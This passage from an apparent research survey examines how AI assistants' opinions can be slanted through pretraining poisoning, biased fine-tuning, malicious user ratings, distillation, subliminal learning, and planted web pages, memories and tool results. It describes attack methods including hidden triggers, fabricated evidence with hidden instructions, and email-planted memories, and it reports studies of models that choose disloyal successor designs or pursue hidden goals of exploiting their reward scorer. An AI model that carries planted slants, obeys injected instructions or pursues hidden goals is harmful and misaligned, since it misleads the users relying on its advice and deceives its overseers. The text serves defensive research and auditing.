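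With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. The attack failed with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens, made up only 0.00016% of their data. Poisoning 0.1% of the data would have required 260 million tokens.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in smaller experiments that planted a switch from English to German or put the poison in fine-tuning data. Larger models seem to need fewer examples to learn a behaviour, which may offset the dilution. But Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors survive realistic later training, and they leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

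An opinion differs from a trigger in how much competition it faces. Let *n* be the number of planted statements on a subject and *m* the number of genuine ones. The planted share of what the model reads about the subject is

*s* = *n* / (*n* + *m*)

A made-up trigger phrase appears nowhere else, so the number of genuine statements, *m*, is zero and the planted share, *s*, is 100% however large the training set grows. For a comparison of Boeing and Airbus, *m* grows with the web. With 250 planted statements and 1,000 genuine ones, *s* is 20%. In a training set 20 times as large, with the same 250 planted statements and 20,000 genuine ones, *s* is about 1.2%. Infusion pumps lie somewhere in between, since few people compare them in public. If *s* is what matters, the count should carry over best to subjects in a data void, where little genuine material exists.

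The table above suggests that, before fine-tuning, the amount of poison may matter more than its share for brand preferences as well, though two rough comparisons can't settle it. The models trained on about 40 tokens per weight, so the training text included about 260,000 poisoned tokens for the 65-million-weight model at a poison rate of 0.01%, and about 280,000 for the 709-million-weight model at 0.001%. Their base versions shifted by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 points, even though the larger model trained on about eleven times as much text. Another pair suggests that additional clean text does dilute the poison somewhat, since 600,000 poisoned tokens shifted the 150-million-weight model by 16.0 points, while 520,000 shifted the largest model by 11.2.

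Even so, 250 comments would fall far short of these amounts. At about 50 tokens each, they contain 12,500 tokens, against 420,000 in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. The lowest dose that Graf and colleagues gave their largest model corresponds to roughly 10,000 comments. At their inclusion rate, placing that many would mean trying 8 million random pages. The figure of 190,000 therefore applies only to placing the comments, not to changing an assistant's opinion. The preference that the larger dose produced almost vanished in fine-tuning.

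Work on more demanding behaviours also suggests that the amount of poisoned data needed depends on the attack. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that a behaviour planted in AI agents survived later training at a poison rate of 0.1%. At rates of 0.01% and below, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts. Yet even in the smallest training set, 0.01% is 1.5 million tokens, more than three times what the gibberish attack required. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because each configuration was run only once and the behaviour was measured after later training.

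The share of poisoned data clearly matters for a third kind of harm, the loss of a model's general command of language. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that this loss grows with the poison rate. Clean data can even help an attack. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), some planted behaviours took hold only when the training set also contained enough ordinary examples.

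### Text that shapes general dispositions

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether pretraining text can shape a model's behaviour more broadly than by instilling a brand preference or a trigger. The web contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model trained on them might learn to predict such behaviour from AI assistants, including itself.

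Researchers trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, lectures and story passages, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then tested each model on scenarios in which it was an AI assistant choosing between two actions. In one scenario, the assistant designs its own successor and can make it faithful either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own.

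The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Adding documents about badly behaved AI raised this to 51%, filtering lowered it to 31%, and adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. On scenarios for which Tice and colleagues had written no matching documents, the good examples still cut the rate from 40% to 6%, while the bad ones made no difference. Training documents about AI in some situations thus affected the model's choices in others, so the resulting tendency is a disposition in the sense used here.

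The good disposition survived fine-tuning. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read the good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model that had read the extra bad examples also behaved better than the ordinary model after fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. But the harm lasted in some of their other runs, which added the documents near the end of pretraining.

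This is only limited evidence that an outside adversary could do the same. The synthetic documents amounted to over 5 billion tokens, a share 1,000 times the lowest poison rate that Graf and colleagues tried. Someone who posts on public websites also can't choose when in training their text will be used, whereas the developer can choose both the amount and the timing. The experiment tested conduct in dramatic dilemmas with two possible answers, and didn't directly test loyalty to a company or a government. It does show that planted text can influence an assistant without imitating a chat, since many of the documents were ordinary prose about AI.

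Filtering seems to work better on knowledge than on dispositions. Tice and colleagues cite *Deep Ignorance* (2025), on removing technical knowledge, as evidence that rigorous filtering can leave a model ignorant of chosen subjects. In their own experiment, removing discussion of AI helped much less than adding good examples. A developer worried about a slant towards one supplier might likewise reduce it more by adding balanced comparisons than by trying to remove every planted comment, though nobody in these studies tested this.

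### Cleaning the data

Graf and colleagues propose, but have not tested, three changes to how developers prepare web text. With comment-aware extraction, the program that converts pages to text would recognise comments and either drop them or filter them separately. Current filters evaluate each page as a whole, so a planted comment can get through if the article is good. Dropping all comments would bring the 71.9% in the calculation, and therefore the chance of inclusion, close to zero, but the developer would also lose the corrections and first-hand experience that readers leave under articles.

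Provenance weighting would give less influence to pages where anyone can post without an account. This avoids having to judge whether a particular comment is sincere, but it penalises honest pages with open forms. A developer could also compare successive crawls of the same page and flag pages with new comments. Busy pages gain comments all the time, so a flag alone is weak evidence of manipulation. It would be stronger evidence if praise for the same pump appeared on hundreds of unrelated pages between one crawl and the next.

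Website owners can reduce the number of pages open to an attacker by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and removing repetitive comments. They already have reasons to do this for their human readers.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. This protects against backdoors much better than against opinions. When Graf and colleagues rewrote poisoned pages this way, random gibberish survived in 1.2% of them, the trigger for a jailbreak in 6.7%, and claims that one brand was better than another in 65.3%. A faithful paraphrase keeps such claims because they are part of the page's meaning.

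Filters that look for suspicious content can also miss poisoned text that doesn't contain the behaviour it teaches. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues taught models secret responses to secret prompts, although neither appeared in the training text. They optimised the poisoned text mathematically to have this effect, using less than 0.005% of the tokens. They wanted to let the owners of a dataset prove that someone had trained on it. They planted arbitrary sequences, so whether the method could plant an opinion is an open question.

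Comment filters don't remove text that a site's owner publishes, including state propaganda. Some developers already filter for such propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian-language text for a training set, on the grounds that Russian law suppresses opposing views on certain topics and leaves only one side on the web. It cites official lists of state-controlled websites, such as the Latvian media regulator's, and also describes filtering by topic.

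Waight and colleagues found that 3.1 million documents in the Chinese part of an open training set, or 1.64%, shared long passages with state-scripted or state-selected news. That was about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because other sites had copied the text. Filtering by a list of websites would therefore miss most of the matches, so a developer would have to search for the copied passages, which requires a collection of the original news texts.

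Languages with little text online are more exposed, because the same amount of planted text makes up a larger share of their training data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media account for up to 17.8% of web data in some of these languages, with Uyghur the highest. Removing all of it would cut the Uyghur text available for training by more than a sixth.

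## Experiments on fine-tuning, user feedback and distillation

Fine-tuning removed most of the brand preference that Graf and colleagues planted in pretraining data. An adversary who can influence later stages of training avoids that loss, and may need only a few dozen examples because those stages use much smaller datasets. The adversary could be the model's maker, a contractor who writes training examples, a user who rates answers, or someone who tampers with a teacher model.

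The idea of biasing a model without making it worse at its task predates today's chatbots. In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) altered a program that summarises news articles so that it wrote more positive summaries whenever an article mentioned a chosen name. Earlier backdoors made a model produce something wrong after the trigger, such as a false label on an image. But an article can be summarised acceptably in many ways, so the altered model can choose a flattering summary that serves both its user and the adversary. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call this model spinning, after the "spin" of public relations. They note that it can't work on tasks with one right answer, where a slanted output would be a mistake.

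An adversary who wants to promote a new politician or product won't find thousands of flattering summaries to train on. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore used a second model, which rated the summariser's output as positive or negative during training. The training rewarded positive summaries of articles that named the politician or product. It also rewarded accurate summaries in general and penalised a positive slant in summaries of other articles.

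The summariser had 140 million weights and trained on about 204,000 BBC articles. Before the attack, 41.2% of its summaries counted as positive. Afterwards, 65.3% did for articles containing the chosen name and 40.3% for articles without it. Its ROUGE-1 score, which measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person, fell only from 41.7 to 40.2. Fifteen other names, some invented, raised the share of positive summaries by 8 to 30 percentage points. The effect also varied with the type of text, from 2.5 points on a large collection of news articles to 23.5 on short dialogues.

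ROUGE counts shared words and doesn't check facts. One test article described the waste heaps left by old shale mines around the Scottish town of Livingston. The original model's summary described the town as home to some of the last remaining miners' communities. The altered model's summary placed it on the River Clyde and described "a strong sense of optimism about the future". Livingston isn't on the Clyde, but this summary had the higher ROUGE-1 score, 37.3 against 32.1. A developer relying on that score would have had no reason to suspect that the model had been altered.

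Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measured the tone of the summaries and left their effect on readers to future work. Most of the experiments below have the same limitation. They count slanted outputs using a classifier, another language model or a search for a brand name. This tests whether a leaning survives and appears in the outputs, but doesn't measure *d*, the change in what a person decides.

The slant could also pass to other models. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov added about 80,000 summaries from the altered model to a clean training set. A new summariser trained on the mixture wrote positive summaries 12.5 points more often than normal. When they trained the altered model further on clean articles, its slant shrank from 24.1 points to 3.6.

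### Planting criticism and planting praise

Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, considered a developer who biases their own model and then offers it for download. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters to speak well or badly of three subjects: abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI. With two of their five methods, the bias was meant to appear only when a question about the subject also contained certain words. With the other three, the subject itself was the trigger. The share of poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data ranged from 5% to 100%.

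Another language model scored the answers from 0 (positive or supportive) to 1 (extremely negative). The unaltered model's answers scored 0.13. The table shows average scores across the three subjects and all poison rates. Das and colleagues then applied two defences, CROW and CleanGen.

| Method | Trigger | After planting praise | After planting criticism | Criticism after CROW | Criticism after CleanGen |
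|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | Words | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| EmbedX | Words | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| VPI | Subject | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| SFT | Subject | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| DPO | Subject | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Subject triggers suit an adversary who wants to influence people, because he doesn't control how they phrase their questions. These triggers were also generally better at producing criticism, but results differed greatly between methods. VPI worked about as well at a poison rate of 5% as at 100%. SFT, ordinary fine-tuning on slanted answers, had almost no effect until every example was poisoned, when the scores for Biden and OpenAI jumped to 0.44 and 0.58. Das and colleagues suspect that VPI did better because GPT-4, a more capable model, wrote its training answers. If so, a few well-written examples may achieve more than many mediocre ones.

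Praise was much harder to plant than criticism. No method brought the score below 0.10, and DPO on average made the model slightly more negative. This is partly because the model started at 0.13 and had little room to become more positive. Das and colleagues offer a second explanation based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. The planted praise had a perplexity of 6.1 to 7.5 and the planted criticism 5.4 to 6.0, so training had to change the model more to make it produce the praise. The higher perplexity of the praise is surprising because the model was already favourable, but the planted praise may have been more effusive than the model's usual tone.

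These results suggest that someone who wants a hospital to buy pumps from supplier A may find it easier to make the assistant critical of supplier B than to make it more positive about A. But the experiment scored answers about one subject at a time, so it would not detect a model that consistently put A at the top of a shortlist without describing A more warmly.

Both defences had drawbacks. CROW fine-tunes the suspect model so that its internal signals change smoothly from one layer to the next, on the theory that a backdoor disturbs them. It weakened the criticism that four of the methods had planted but not the criticism from VPI, and some of the models that had been trained to give praise became more negative than the original model. It also damaged the models' general abilities. The original model answered 46% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. After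 CROW, average scores for the different attacks fell to between 23% and 41%, while guessing at random among the four options would score about 25%.

CleanGen runs a second, trusted model alongside the suspect one and replaces words that the suspect model gives a suspiciously high probability. It restored the scores to near normal and preserved the models' performance on MMLU, but the user has to keep two models in memory, which doubles the computation. The test also favoured the defender, because the trusted model was the one the attacker had started from. A customer who has a clean copy of that model could often just use it instead.

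### What one user's ratings can change

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that training a model on its users' ratings isn't reliably safe, even though each user contributes only a tiny share of the feedback and can't write the answers he rates.

In one attack, a user asks the model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, then gives a thumbs up when the false one appears. Training on ratings can't reinforce a statement the model never produces, and it has little effect on one the model always produces. Ratings can have the most effect on a statement that appears about half the time. When the developer trains on these ratings, the model learns to prefer the false statement even when nobody asks it to choose at random, and the update reaches every user.

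Hillel and colleagues simulated this with Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights. They trained it on 2,000 rated answers, 200 from the attacker and the rest from a public dataset of ordinary preferences. The false claim concerned an invented animal called a "wag". In questions with two options, the model chose the false claim 5% of the time before training and 51% afterward, or 65% if the attacker had included the target question in his requests. Its score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed.

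The attack worked even better with false financial news, which the model chose 80.7% of the time, up from 34%. The high starting rate shows that the model was already unreliable on such questions. With 10,000 ratings from other users and only 100 from the attacker, which one determined person could easily give, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share, as in the backdoor experiments of Souly and colleagues.

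But most of the effect disappeared when the model had to answer in its own words. It went back to its original answers about invented animals and financial news, even with up to 5,000 ratings, 40% of them malicious. With 10,000 ratings, half of them malicious, it gave false answers 16% of the time. A single user is unlikely to supply 5,000 ratings, let alone half of a developer's feedback. For false facts, the evidence that one user can change what a model tells everyone therefore comes from multiple-choice tests.

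Insecure code was the exception. With the standard 200 malicious ratings, the model wrote programs that skipped a security check in 60% of its answers to open requests. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to strengthen something a model already does than to make it contradict what it knows. Favouring one supplier over another might also be easier to train, because the model can already recommend either. But the coding experiment concerned one specific setting in a program, and the study didn't test recommendations.

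The result also depended on which method the developer used to train the model on the ratings. The figures above are for KTO. With DPO, another common method, the model chose the false claim in only 11% of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 5% of open answers. Hillel and colleagues used ready-made sets of ratings for small models and did not test a commercial product, which may have safeguards. They did test the first step on a stronger model, GPT-5, which gave the false statement 43% of the time when asked to choose at random.

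A developer could limit how many ratings it accepts from one account, or ignore ratings of answers that a user had dictated. Either would take little effort, though an attacker with many accounts could get around the limit. Hillel and colleagues call for better defences but don't test these measures.

### From teacher to student

In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) measured how far a bias spreads when a student model is distilled from a teacher model. They imagined an adversary who bribes a few contractors who write fine-tuning examples. He can add poisoned examples to the teacher's training data once and controls nothing after that. The student's developer may have no contact with him and may never see the poisoned examples.

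The main experiment used a teacher with 9 billion weights and a student with 2 billion, both from Google's Gemma 2 family. The teacher trained on 10,000 examples covering 20 tasks. The student trained on 5,000 of the teacher's answers, covering 10 other tasks. The planted examples contained advertisements for Gibble, a fictional company. In one, a customer's review complained that a glass product had shattered, and the summary of the review recommended shopping at Gibble instead.

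Chaudhari and colleagues tried a narrow and a broad version of the attack. In the narrow one, 25 poisoned examples, or 0.25% of the teacher's data, trained the teacher to advertise only when it summarised product reviews. The teacher advertised in 69.4% of those summaries and the student in 76.9%, and neither advertised in other tasks. The broad version used 50 examples, or 0.5%, spread over many tasks. On the kinds of task in the student's training data, the teacher advertised 69.2% of the time and the student 73.6%. On tasks that neither had trained on, the teacher advertised 5.6% of the time and the student 33.4%.

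Further experiments planted other leanings in the teacher and used a student from a different family, Alibaba's Qwen.

| Planted leaning | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Sets children's poems in the United States | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Suggests a meat dish when summarising recipe reviews | 46.8% | 72.4% |
| Adds a fraudulent link to review summaries | 82.8% | 92.2% |
| Writes password programs with predictable randomness | 75.8% | 88.5% |

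The student showed the leaning more often than the teacher in every case. In the main experiment, the differences on familiar tasks were smaller than the variation between the three runs, so they are weak evidence on their own. The increase on unfamiliar tasks was much too large to be explained by that variation, and it also appeared with other pairs of models.

The bias may grow during distillation because the student is trained on a much higher share of advertisements than the teacher was. The teacher's training data contained 50 advertisements among 10,000 examples, a poison rate of 0.5%. If the teacher then advertised in 69% of the 5,000 answers it wrote for the student, about 3,450 of the student's examples contained advertisements, with no further work by the adversary. A student trained on such data would plausibly learn to include advertisements in any answer. In the narrow version,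 review summaries made up only a tenth of the student's examples, so its poison rate would have been about 7%.

The adversary had an advantage that he might lack in practice, because he drew his examples from the same kinds of task that the student's developer would later use, though not from the same questions. The fine-tuning sets were also small. At a large company, 25 examples would be a far smaller share of the data, and they might not be enough if their share matters more than their number.

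The main experiment counted an answer as slanted when it contained the word "Gibble", and a brand name in a review summary is easy to notice. The poems and meat dishes are better models of a subtle disposition, because a single poem set in Texas doesn't reveal the slant.

Common filters for training data did not catch the planted answers. One filter removes text with high perplexity, but the planted answers averaged 7.8 and the ordinary ones 14.1, so it would have removed ordinary answers first. A toxic-language detector flagged none of the planted answers. A language model that rated answers for bias scored the planted ones in the same range as the ordinary ones. Standard tests didn't reveal the attack either, because both models kept their general abilities.

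Chaudhari and colleagues suggest checking each example against written rules for its task. A rule for review summaries might forbid recommendations of other products, and a rule for code might allow only approved software libraries. The check looks for content that the task doesn't call for, so it doesn't require knowing what the adversary wants. The proposal is untested, and it would work less well when the task is to make recommendations, since an answer that recommends A's pumps to a purchasing manager breaks no rule.

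### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the distillation experiments above, someone who read enough of the teacher's answers could have seen the leaning. Cloud and colleagues (2025) described a stranger effect they named subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and then had it continue sequences of numbers. The numbers never mentioned cats, but a student trained on them sometimes took on the teacher's enthusiasm. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that the effect appeared reliably in several OpenAI models and an openly available Qwen model.

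The effect came with a condition. Traits passed mainly between models that shared the same base model, meaning that they had started from the same weights, and Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change *δ*, which gave it the trait. Let the matrix *J* describe how the model's outputs on the number sequences respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jδ*. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

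Δ = *η* *J*ᵀ*Jδ*

where *η* is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether the student has moved towards the teacher, take the product of the two changes:

*δ* · Δ = *η* ‖*Jδ*‖² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so the step never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever the training text is about. Imitating the teacher's numbers can therefore make the student more like the teacher in other respects. If the student had different starting weights, it would have a different *J* and the guarantee would no longer hold. Even with the same starting weights, the argument applies only to a small step and doesn't show that any particular trait will transfer.

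It also doesn't cover a teacher that is merely instructed to love cats, because that teacher's weights are unchanged. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) may explain this case. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that pushes a model's behaviour in one direction when added to its internal signals. According to this account, the student mainly learns such a vector from the teacher's outputs and then applies it to everything it writes.

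The signal seems to be concentrated in a few places in the text. Other researchers had found that it lies mostly where teachers with different traits would choose a different next token. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) examined more than 14,000 training sequences from teachers that either liked owls or tended to give malicious answers. It measured how much each token favoured the trait over neutral behaviour. On average, five tokens accounted for 67% of the total for owls and 71% for malicious answers.

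Researchers still disagree about when subliminal learning occurs. The steering-vector study reports that it occurred only when fine-tuning trained a small set of additional weights and left the rest unchanged. The title of the LoRA study also suggests a link to this method. If subliminal learning does depend on it, developers who retrain all of a model's weights would have less to worry about. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) concludes that teacher and student need not share starting weights, pretraining text, size or even architecture. That would extend the risk beyond closely related models, to which it had seemed confined.

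For now, a developer can't assume that choosing an unrelated teacher or training all the weights makes distillation safe. But an adversary can't readily use the effect. He would need to control a teacher whose output someone else wants to train on, and a fondness for owls is much simpler than a disposition to favour one government in political advice.

### What an auditor needs

Subliminal learning limits how much anyone can learn from reading training data, because the data may contain nothing suspicious. With a record of which model produced each dataset, a developer would at least know which teacher models to examine and, if one turns out to be compromised, which students to check. A record of which contractor wrote each example would help in the same way with human-written data, since a few dozen odd examples look less like chance if they all came from the same person.

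Current checks fell short in two studies from 2026. In *Phantom Transfer*, researchers planted a leaning through training data, and the checks they tested only partly detected it. Lamerton and Roger planted a loyalty, and their audits detected it only some of the time.

Auditors who don't have the training data can compare a model's answers with and without a particular name. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested a version of this on altered summarisers. They inserted each of 40 company names into test articles and measured how much the summaries changed. The trigger, "Twitter", stood out in all three models. "Facebook" also scored high in an altered model, probably because its meaning is similar. The auditor doesn't need to know what kind of slant to look for, but does need a list of names that includes the trigger.

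Longer lists require more summaries and produce more false alarms. With a test set of 11,332 articles, the size of the BBC set described above, 40 names would require more than 450,000 summaries. If the scores of innocent names followed a normal distribution, about 1.25% would exceed the alarm threshold by chance. A list of 2,000 names would then produce about 25 false alarms, which an auditor could investigate one by one. A list of every company that sells something to hospitals would be harder to manage. The adversary could also train the model to change its output less when the name appears, but in the experiments this also weakened the slant.

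Access to a model's weights and training data makes a hidden goal much easier to find. In the auditing exercise mentioned earlier, from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), the model's hidden goal was to exploit errors in the automated system that scored its answers during training. Four teams investigated without knowing what they were looking for. Three had the weights and training data, and they found the goal by searching the data, questioning the model and using tools that break its internal signals down into recognisable concepts. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, did not find it.

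The exercise doesn't settle how well auditors would detect a planted loyalty. The hidden goal had no human beneficiary, and it affected the model's behaviour in many situations, unlike a bias confined to one industry. The teams also knew they were taking part in an exercise, whereas a company auditing its own model may have no particular reason to expect a problem.

Later work suggests that auditors can still make progress without such access. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained models to act on a piece of information while denying that they had it. Many of the techniques it tested, including some that needed no access to the weights, helped an auditor work out the secret. A disposition may be harder to extract than a fact, because a model can favour A's pumps without containing any statement that it does so.

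The developer can audit the weights and the data, but that audit doesn't protect users if the developer planted the slant. A hospital that buys the finished assistant can usually only ask it questions.

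## Experiments on retrieved pages, memory and tools

An adversary who can't influence an assistant's training can still slant its answers through the pages, memories and tool results that it reads. He changes the input *c* in P(*a* | *q*, *c*, *w*), but not the weights *w*. This works because developers train assistants to rely on the documents they receive. A model needs its search results to answer questions about this year's prices, so it may repeat a false price that it finds there.

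Suppose the hospital's purchasing manager asks her procurement agent for an overview of infusion pumps. One page it opens contains a review that supplier A's consultant wrote under a false name, and the agent saves the gist to its memory. A week later she asks which pumps to buy. The agent recalls its note, looks up prices with a comparison tool and recommends A's pumps. The consultant could have influenced the recommendation through the page, the memory or the tool, and researchers have mostly tested these routes separately.

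### How a planted page gets selected

Retrieval often starts with a program that converts the question and every passage in a collection into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program then passes the few best matches to the model. *TRIS* (2026), which proposes a filter against planted passages, describes an earlier attack, PoisonedRAG, in which one part of each planted passage made the program select it and another part led the model to a false answer. Five planted passages per question were enough for the attack to succeed more than 90% of the time.

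*ToxicRAG* (2026) allows the attacker only one document per question. Success again requires two events:

P(success) = P(selected) × P(adopted | selected)

A large collection offers little protection. *ADMIT* (2025) describes an attack on automated fact-checkers that succeeded 86% of the time on average with less than one planted passage per million, or fewer than five in a collection of 5 million. The poison rate matters less here than in training because the model never reads the whole collection. If it receives five passages and one is planted, the attacker has written a fifth of its evidence. But *ADMIT* notes that simpler attacks, which add several false passages, fail easily when the fact-checker also retrieves genuine evidence.

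*Divide and Doubt* (2026) tests its attacks under fairly strict conditions. The collections contain 2.7 million and 5.2 million Wikipedia passages. In one setting, the attacker can't see how the retrieval program ranks or scores passages. The researchers insert the planted passages, freeze the collection and use it with every model, so nobody can rewrite a passage that failed. An attack counts as successful only if the answer contains the false claim and omits the true one. That rule suits questions with one right answer, but it would miss a comparison that discussed both suppliers fairly and leaned towards A at the end, even though that answer would satisfy the consultant.

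Live search is harder to test. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) measures how often search agents endorse manipulated web content, but it uses stored search results, about 30% of which contain only a snippet of the page. Its rates therefore don't reflect how pages compete for a high rank. *EcoGEO* (2026) used an invented product and guaranteed it a place among real search results, because getting a real search engine to return it would have meant publishing false information. When an agent searched for the product by name, it found the researchers' supporting pages. The same could happen to the procurement agent if it checked the review with a second search and the consultant had written most of what exists on the subject.

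### False evidence and hidden instructions

A planted page can contain false evidence, which the model weighs against everything else it reads, or a hidden instruction, which the model follows. *Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in an attack called Ghostwriter. A small language model first rewrites a bare claim with invented statistics, case studies and authoritative phrasing. A hidden instruction then directs the target model to adopt the claim when a question touches on the claim's subject, and to answer normally otherwise.

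The 729 claims included brand promotion, medical and political falsehoods, and stereotypes. For each claim, the researchers asked a direct question and a practical one, such as which of two candidates to hire. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (contradicts the claim) to 10 (fully supports it). On brand claims, the attack raised the scores of GPT-4o's own answers from 2.6 to 9.0 for direct questions and from 3.0 to 8.8 for practical ones. Twenty people rated a sample of 30 answers, and their ratings agreed closely with the automated scores.

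The researchers also replaced Ghostwriter's invented evidence with a short sentence supporting the claim, the kind of text PoisonedRAG uses. The table shows average scores for three models.

| Subject of the claim | No attack | Short supporting sentence | Invented evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brands | 2.5 | 8.2 | 9.5 |
| Age | 2.3 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| Medicine | 2.6 | 3.9 | 9.0 |
| Politics | 1.5 | 3.1 | 8.9 |
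| Race | 2.2 | 2.6 | 8.2 |

Both kinds of text came with the same hidden instruction, so the invented evidence explains the difference. One sentence was enough to promote a brand, but political and medical claims needed the invented studies. The scoring probably exaggerates this contrast, because answers also earn points for citing concrete evidence, which Ghostwriter supplies.

Without the instruction, the models also supported the claims less and tended to quote the invented evidence. Under the full attack, they attributed the claim to an outside source in only 5% of a sample of answers and added new supporting arguments in 65%. With the short sentence, they named an outside source in 70% and never added arguments. The manager can discount a claim attributed to "one review", but she has no such cue when the agent presents the claim as its own analysis.

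Models behind a separate safety classifier resisted only partly. GPT-5.4 gave strong support, a score of 8 or more, to 23 or 27 of 33 claims, depending on which model had written the evidence, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 22 or 28. Almost all the resistance came from the classifier, which blocked some inputs before the model could answer, and the model still endorsed the claim when an input got through.

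The researchers attached the evidence and the instruction directly to the user's question, so these results don't show that a web page could do the same. Attaching them sets P(selected) to 1 and puts the instruction where a model normally receives its user's requests. This resembles an attack by the maker of an app that passes questions on to a commercial model. In a further test on nine platforms, the researchers delivered 20 of the most effective claims through system prompts, connected tools and intercepted messages. All 20 worked on eight of the platforms, but none came through a live search.

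### How one memory entry affects later conversations

A memory entry can outlast the page it came from. Some early experiments made planting one look too easy. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) objects that the attackers in two well-known studies could write directly to the agent's memory or talk to the agent themselves. *MemPoison* (2026) also criticises simplifying assumptions in earlier work and tests memory systems that save only selected information.

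Torres and colleagues tested an attacker who could only send email. Their attack is also called GhostWriter but is unrelated to the one above. In one example, the attacker sends an email saying that a colleague has a new address. The agent saves the address, and when its user later writes to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker. Across five agent designs and four models, the agents saved about 98% of the planted entries, partly because such agents tend to save every interaction, and about 60% of the attacks took effect.

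Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, likewise let the attacker control only outside material, such as a document that the user shares. The document contains text meant to make the assistant save a false memory about the user, for instance that she prefers a certain brand. The researchers tested six models with 700 combinations of documents and false memories. The table shows results for three of the models on memories about preferences, beliefs and conversational behaviour. In the first row, the planted text was a fake user review. In the second, another model had repeatedly revised the text to make assistants save the memory.

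| Step | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves the memory from a fake review | 4.2% | 0.0% | 79.0% |
| Saves it from optimised text | 99.8% | 64.2% | 96.2% |
| Recalls it for a related question | 92% | 91% | 95% |
| Acts on it once recalled | 54% | 69% | 85% |
| Recalls it for an unrelated question | 6% | 6% | 5% |

These rates give a rough estimate for the procurement agent, starting from the moment it opens the consultant's review. If it runs on GPT-5.5, the chance that the review affects the recommendation a week later is

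0.042 × 0.92 × 0.54 ≈ 0.02

The same calculation gives 0.64 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Optimised text raises the estimates to 0.50 and 0.78. Pulipaka and colleagues calculated that optimised text succeeds across all the steps 41% to 74% of the time for related questions, depending on the model, and at most 1% of the time for unrelated ones.

The entry therefore makes the assistant favour A when the manager asks about pumps, and she notices nothing in her other conversations. Commercial manipulation was among the easiest goals to plant. Success rates also depend on how the product handles memory. When a separate program decided what to save, optimised text succeeded 75.0% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 13.6% with Claude. In the ordinary web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, the assistant saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts. But the researchers had picked those 25 from attacks that had already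 worked, and they tested only the first step, saving the memory.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed a planted entry for longer. They added poisoned text to one tool result during the first task of an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna, then had the agent continue with ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. They tested five memory systems this way. The last three columns show how often the agent did what the attacker wanted in a later task.

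| Memory system | Poison saved | Poison recalled in later tasks | Plain text | Optimised text | Mixed tasks, after about 50 earlier conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% |

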